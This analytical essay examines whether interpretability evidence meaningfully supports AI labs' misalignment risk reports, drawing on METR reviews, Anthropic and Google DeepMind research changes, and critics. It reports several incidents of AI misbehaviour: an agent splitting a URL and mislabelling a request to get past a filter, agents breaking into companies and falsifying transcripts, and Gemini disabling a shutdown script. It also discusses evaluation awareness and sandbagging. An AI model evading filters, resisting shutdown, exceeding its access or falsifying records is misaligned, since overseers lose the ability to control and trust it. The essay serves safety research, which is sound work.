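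METR doesn't mention interpretability in the summary of its review. Its recommendations include deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of disguised misaligned reasoning. Interpretability researchers would like to do both investigations, but METR doesn't specify which methods Anthropic should use. The steering results could not have settled METR's doubt, because the steered model still showed a fairly high rate of unspoken evaluation awareness.

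By April, Anthropic had a much stronger model to assess, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in its risk update that it didn't believe the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. But it had seen earlier versions of the model hide what they were doing in rare cases.

### The weight of internals in August 2026

Claim 3 of the August report, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, depends on four supporting claims:

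| Supporting claim | Ground | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Experience with earlier Claude models | "unlikely" |
| 3.2 | Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment | "somewhat unlikely" |
| 3.3 | The way Anthropic trained these particular models | "somewhat unlikely" |
| 3.4 | The alignment assessment | "unlikely" |

Evidence from model internals is used mainly in the assessment for Claim 3.4, which also includes a great deal of behavioural testing. Interpretability is not named in any of the eight claims or the supporting claims listed under them.

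A weakness in Claim 3.4 is that the model may recognise that it is being assessed. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thinks this only partially undermines the results. He thinks it could undermine them "quite a bit", and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned, since such a model has the most reason to behave well when tested. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Much of what Anthropic knows about unspoken awareness comes from NLAs and similar interpretability tools, so it is partly admitting that these tools may miss some of that awareness.

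Later results have made the problem look larger. Anthropic used white-box tools to score audit transcripts for whether Claude internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold for this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly older models. An AI judge assigned the scores, and some may be false alarms. Even so, to infer from these audits how the model behaves elsewhere, a reader needs to know whether its choices would have been worse if it had not treated the situation as a test. According to cheema, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of that.

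Mowshowitz is more positive about internals as evidence for Claim 1. Anthropic supports this claim with tests showing that its models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their chains of thought, disguising their actions, and misbehaving selectively. A capable model might deliberately underperform on these tests. Mowshowitz writes that the NLA evidence provides "some reassurance" against this, but he remains sceptical of the evidence as a whole.

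凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic also used an NLA to interpret one incident. A Mythos 5 agent had to extract data from a public web page although its rules barred it from the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the agent described a second request as a harmless connection test and split the address into pieces to get past the filter. Anthropic said the NLA readings confirmed that the agent was deliberately looking for a way round the restriction. Splitting the address is already strong evidence of that, so the NLA probably added little, though it did give Anthropic a reason not to accept the agent's innocent description.

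### METR's second review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's verdict on the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during the process.

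Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

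This is a severe judgement, but it concerns Anthropic's evidence as a whole, not interpretability specifically. A report can fail to rule out misalignment because the monitoring has gaps or the behavioural tests are unrealistic, however good the white-box tools are. The review does show that METR could reach the same conclusion as Anthropic on grounds that have little to do with reading activations.

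### Removing the white-box evidence

One way to measure what interpretability contributes is to delete it from the argument and see whether the conclusion survives. For the 2025 pilot this is easy, because there was little or nothing to delete. For the later reports, a simple calculation helps. Let *p* be the probability of severe hidden misalignment before an assessment, and *m* the probability that the assessment would miss it. If the assessment finds nothing, and would never raise a false alarm, the probability afterwards is

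*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p* is 2%. If a behavioural audit that would miss half of such cases finds nothing, the probability falls to 1.0%. If the model usually recognises the audit, and the audit would therefore miss 95% of cases, the probability falls only to 1.9%. The table shows the effect of adding a white-box test that also finds nothing, assuming that the test's mistakes are independent of the audit's.

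| White-box test | With an audit that misses 50% | With an audit that misses 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Misses 87% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Misses 25% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Misses 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The 2% is invented, but the 87% miss rate is roughly that of agents with an NLA and no training data in the audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At that rate, removing the white-box test makes almost no difference. The 25% miss rate assumes that ten such attempts are independent, but repeated attempts with one tool tend to fail for the same reasons. A test that missed only 10% would reduce the risk about tenfold, even alongside an audit that the model could detect. People hope for a white-box test this reliable, but no tool has yet shown such reliability on a range of hidden goals.

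The reports' wording supports the same conclusion. If Anthropic dropped Claim 3.4, it would still have one argument that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely", though it might have to weaken "very unlikely" a little. Dropping only the white-box part of 3.4 would presumably matter less. Claim 1 is harder to judge, because so much depends on it and because nobody has said how much of Anthropic's confidence in it comes from NLAs.

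White-box evidence can also weaken the case that a model poses low risk, as the steering experiments on Opus 4.6 and the awareness scores for Mythos 5.2 did. A risk report needs such evidence, but it is unusual support for that case.

The main change in Anthropic's overall verdict came in August, when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty about how models behave in cybersecurity settings rather than interpretability findings. 凤凰网 links the change to Claude's break-ins at three companies. Mowshowitz likewise writes that Anthropic's claims alone implied a very low risk, and that it chose the higher level out of caution.

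Redwood Research, a safety organisation, has criticised the case for relying on the Mythos Preview assessment. But it also thinks alignment assessments of current models aren't critical, because models at this capability level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, the conclusion about risk depends little on the alignment assessment, and therefore little on its white-box evidence. This argument works only while capabilities stay limited. METR's agreement with Anthropic and the pilot's appeal to experience with similar models have the same weakness. As models become more capable, these reasons will stop applying, and Anthropic will need better evidence about what its models are trying to do. The models' written reasoning may not provide it, because Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had again exposed chains of thought to grading during training.

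### Comparable arguments from OpenAI and Google

Other developers publish plenty of safety evidence but seldom assemble it into an argument like this. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* credits Meta's safety report on its Muse Spark model with combining its evidence into an overall assessment of the risk of losing control. It found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 contained substantial relevant evidence, for instance about monitoring, but did this less well.

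OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes three approaches: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke misaligned behaviour. It doesn't list interpretability separately, which suggests that examining model internals is not a main part of how OpenAI measures alignment. The company doesn't necessarily ignore internals, since its auditors could still use white-box tools and its researchers have used sparse autoencoders to study misalignment.

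Google doesn't appear to have published a comparable argument from numbered claims. It did take part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside these companies could start operating without permission. METR wrote the report, so it can't show how Google would argue that its own models are safe or whether Google would use interpretability to do so.

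### The five tests applied to a safety argument

White-box evidence is meant to make particular claims more credible, such as the claim that models lack covert capabilities. This proposed use is fairly concrete, but Anthropic could make it more so by stating in advance which findings about a model's internals would lead it to withdraw a claim.

Nobody has tested a whole risk report on a model already known to be safe or unsafe. Researchers could give one team a harmless model and another team a model with a planted goal, have both write the case for safety, and see whether reviewers could tell which case was false. They could then repeat the exercise without white-box tools. The closest test so far is the audit of Claude versions that Anthropic had trained as overt saboteurs, in which a researcher succeeded by reading conversations.

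The conclusions in Anthropic's risk reports currently rest mostly on simpler evidence than interpretability. METR accepted them largely because of uneventful deployment in one case and limited capabilities in the other. The record on production use is better, because Anthropic has applied white-box tools to several of the models covered by its reports, all of which it was selling or using heavily. There is no public sign that reading a model's activations changed the risk level given in any of these reports, or led Anthropic to restrict a model it would otherwise have deployed.

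## Why two laboratories redirected their interpretability teams

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic were among the roughly 30 researchers who wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in January 2025. The survey listed monitoring and auditing AI systems among the hoped-for uses of the research. By December 2026, both men's teams had turned away from full reverse engineering as their main approach to achieving those uses. Their two announcements come close to an assessment of whether the field has delivered what it promised, though both teams were judging their own work.

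### What Google DeepMind gave up

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and colleagues announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had hoped that a nearly complete account of how a network works would eventually help make advanced AI safe. It now starts with a safety problem and uses whatever method solves it. Asked whether this is just giving up, the team answers "Maybe?" It has given up on complete reverse engineering, but it doesn't think safety requires that.

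The team still thinks interpretability has produced useful tools, but says they all came from very incomplete understanding. In its view, a network has some readable structure that explains the main influences on its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect its performance. Researchers have made progress on the readable structure but very little on the rest. Models have also changed, and the team found that most existing techniques struggle with large models that carry out long tasks and write long chains of thought.

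Nanda and colleagues are most critical of their own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took up much of 2024. The SAEs' reconstruction scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. The team learned far more from practical tasks, such as the one on which SAEs performed worse than ordinary probes.

Nanda also expects to learn less from finding no misalignment than many people hope. Henry (2026), in the blog post *Whatever the Odds*, quotes him as optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most model problems is much more ambitious, because with a reliable detector, finding nothing would be informative.

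### How a proxy task works

The team replaced its old scores with proxy tasks. A researcher first works out how a project could help make advanced AI safe, then picks a problem that someone has to solve along the way. The team calls this problem a North Star. It usually concerns future models, so the researcher can't work on it directly and instead uses a proxy task, which is a related task on today's models that gives clear feedback.

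In the ethanol example, the North Star might be to find out whether a powerful future model is hiding dangerous knowledge. The proxy task might be to pick out current models trained to give false chemistry answers. Before starting, the researcher should ask whether success on the proxy task would be good evidence of progress on the North Star, and choose another task if it wouldn't.

A proxy task can also test an explanation. If a researcher thinks a model attacked a company because it assumed it had permission, the researcher can predict what the model will do when the prompt forbids access, then check the prediction.

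The team lets researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, after which they have to show that what they found helps with some task. If they can't, they may extend the period once. The team also wants a stronger justification for projects on toy models or very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, because the findings may not apply to larger models.

### Simple methods first

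One of the team's investigations shows why it starts with simple methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and had to run a command to get each new one. A message warned that the computer would shut down before the model had finished, and the model could see the script that controlled the shutdown. It sometimes disabled the script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

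Gemini's chain of thought suggested that it resisted shutdown because it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow, though the behavior could look like self-preservation. The researchers relied on the chain of thought because tools that read activations were expensive to run on Gemini. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. This explanation may not hold for every model, because Palisade, a research group that studies AI risks, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction.

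Nanda and colleagues recommend spending a few days on prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought before trying anything more elaborate. Complicated methods have more settings to tune and more places for bugs, and nobody will use one that is too complicated.

They also widened their definition of the field to cover any work that uses a model's internals or tries to explain its behaviour. This makes sense for a team that cares more about results than labels, but it also makes successes easier to credit to interpretability. For example, the shutdown investigation counts as successful interpretability research under the new definition, whereas under the older one it showed that a simpler method was enough.

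The team's main example of its new approach comes from Anthropic, where Lindsey's team suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Nanda and colleagues say the model then misbehaved roughly 8% of the time, but that was about the highest rate for any of the 14 directions Anthropic tried. Lindsey's team also doesn't quite follow their method, because it explores first. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. Nanda and colleagues accept that this works for Lindsey's team but doubt that many of their readers could do the same.

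### Anthropic's reasons

Google DeepMind's team changed direction largely because it was disappointed with its earlier research. The reasons Lindsey gave a year later had more to do with demand for investigations. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody had to find out why and explain it to the public. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

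Lindsey also expects it to become harder to catch problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Technical primer* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute the day before Lindsey's update, also warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

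If models write down less of their reasoning, a tool that reads activations becomes more valuable even if it doesn't improve, but the greater need for it isn't evidence that it works. When Anthropic investigated its own cybersecurity incidents, it called the main white-box results inconclusive on their own. The clearest diagnosis came from replaying edited transcripts.

According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 made no use of model internals. METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had looked into ways of falsifying their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Evidence from activations would have been especially valuable because the agents could not have edited it so easily.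 But the investigators couldn't even question the main model involved, and METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the word "interpretability".

Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training. Lindsey allows 6 to 18 months for much of the other work, which means until some point between June 2027 and June 2028, so some of it could arrive after Amodei's deadline.

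### The critics' case

In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. When he graded the post's claims around the end of 2024, he had become unsure about this one, but he still couldn't name a technique from mechanistic interpretability that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model. The nearest candidate came from a company called Sieve, which reported that SAEs controlled a model better than prompting did when inputs were very long, but Segerie thought this might still be a toy example.

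Much of the later evidence supports Segerie. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than probes at detecting harmful prompts and worse than plain instructions at steering models. On AuditBench, the best tools for finding planted behaviours didn't read activations. Probes that detect misuse are the clearest exception, though Segerie could reply that they aren't mechanistic interpretability. That would save his claim, but it would then have little bearing on the wider kind of work that laboratories now fund.

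He had also written that auditing a model for deception with interpretability was out of reach. In his review he called that a little too strong and proposed instead that auditing deception *without* interpretability is "currently much simpler". The revised claim still looks right for the planted saboteurs that a researcher caught by reading conversations. It fits the Sonnet 4.5 tests less well, because a prompt could not have replaced steering there.

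Another of Segerie's objections has held up well. He argued that a feature's label doesn't show whether the feature represents knowing about lies, being able to lie or actually lying. Anthropic's "transgressive action" features for Claude Mythos have the same problem. He also expected an SAE to miss a sleeper agent's deception if the SAE's training text never triggered it. Something similar happened in Anthropic's auditing game, where AI agents won only if the SAE's training text included the documents describing the planted goal.

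He withdrew some of his claims. He no longer thinks that useful interpretability research would be too dangerous to publish, and he admits that he undervalued scientific understanding. He also thinks he was overconfident when he dismissed control through activations as a new form of prompting or fine-tuning, though that view has held up fairly well in later comparisons of steering with prompting.

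In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raise a more general doubt about whether anyone can understand a very complex system by working up from its smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by following individual molecules. They add that there may be no explanation of a huge model that is both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns across a model's activations as a whole.

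The methods that companies have used most successfully fit that preference. Misuse probes and the testing directions that Anthropic derived from pairs of prompts use whole activations and don't require knowing how individual neurons or features interact. Attribution graphs, which try to trace those interactions, have fewer recorded successes. The graph for the 491 answer usefully supported a diagnosis that another tool had already suggested.

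None of this shows that reverse engineering is impossible. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who worked on AxBench, replies to such arguments in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) by pointing out that people designed neural networks and can inspect every part of them. Biologists face a harder problem and haven't given up. Cammarata has a more specific reason for hope. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% were. He calls his essay a working hypothesis. Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept the result and still doubt that anyone can explain what all those neurons do together.

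### The case for basic research

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to Segerie that this was the wrong way to judge new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to give a practical reason for studying the planets. Potts adds that people thought number theory irrelevant until modern encryption needed it, and once mocked neural networks.

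These examples show that a field can become useful long after people have dismissed it, but not how often this happens, because Potts and Ngo chose fields that succeeded. An estimate would also have to count the dismissed fields that stayed useless. The examples are a good reason to keep some basic research going, but they can't settle how much.

Potts acknowledged in August 2025 that he still had no success story for interpretability in safety. Earlier that year, a version of GPT-4o had become extremely sycophantic. According to Potts, OpenAI noticed this from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an activation. If interpretability had played a meaningful part, Potts would have been convinced that it could help with safety. He might now have a success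 story, because he was writing before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and before either company described its misuse probes.

Potts also says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave, and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. He thinks interpretability research should depend less on AI safety for its justification.

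Orgad and colleagues' standard also allows early work, provided somebody takes the later steps. In their example, the memory idea became a tested editing method.

Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research might produce the most important insights and that a two-week limit might sacrifice some of them. Their own team disagrees about how much undirected research to do. But they argue that researchers enjoy it so much that there is probably too much of it, so the next person to choose a project should lean towards practical problems. That advice depends on how many people already do each kind of work, which the team admits it finds hard to judge.

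### From handwritten digits to a release audit

Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders is a useful test of the case for basic research because the company published its doubts early. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researchers began with tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits, which they expected to be easier than language models. They found features for different ways of drawing each digit, but no clear sign that these were the network's own concepts rather than just groups of similar images. Accurate reconstruction required either about as many features as images or many features active at once. The problem was harder than they expected, and they moved on to language models.

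Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had given confusing results on handwritten digits, but by January 2024 Anthropic's researchers had used them to find features in an eight-layer language model, including ones for Hebrew, email spam and causes of death. They also had preliminary results from models with billions of parameters. They applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet that May, and in September 2025 Anthropic reported using SAE features in an audit of Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, to look for signs that it recognised its safety tests.

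The audit did grow out of the earlier work, but that doesn't support the claim that nobody can name a payoff in advance. The researchers were already looking for "potentially safety-relevant features" in the eight-layer model 20 months before the audit. The audit also didn't depend on SAEs. Nanda and colleagues note that the SAE features did no better than simpler steering directions, despite years of work on SAEs.

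The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 may belong to the same line of research. Both tools are autoencoders, and Joshua Batson worked on both the digit experiments and the NLA paper. But these links don't show that Anthropic needed the earlier work to invent NLAs.

### When a proxy task stops tracking the goal

A proxy task is useful only while success at it goes together with success at the real task. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 models with planted goals, and 80 of them learned their goal from documents that describe it. One tool finds 76 of those goals and 2 of the other 20, for a total of 78. A new version finds all 80 of the documented goals but only 1 of the others, for a total of 81. A team that followed the score would adopt the new version, although it is half as good at finding goals that nobody wrote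 down, which is probably the kind that real misalignment would involve.

Nanda and colleagues anticipated this problem. In their example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep asking how success on their task could fail to reflect progress toward the ultimate goal, to test their methods on different data, and to change the task when it no longer measures that progress.

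The advice is sound, but it doesn't specify who should check, how often, or what result should make a team abandon its task. A team that has spent months improving its score is poorly placed to judge. It also can't quickly check its work against the North Star, which usually concerns models that don't exist yet.

Anthropic's first auditing game, which Nanda and colleagues praise as a proxy task that tests real understanding of a model, shows how hard the problem is. In a footnote, they add that some winning solutions amounted to a fancy search for suspicious documents, and that it is highly unclear whether these would work on a real hidden goal. Success in that game could not have settled the question. Stronger evidence came only later, from the AI agents that failed with an SAE trained on other text.
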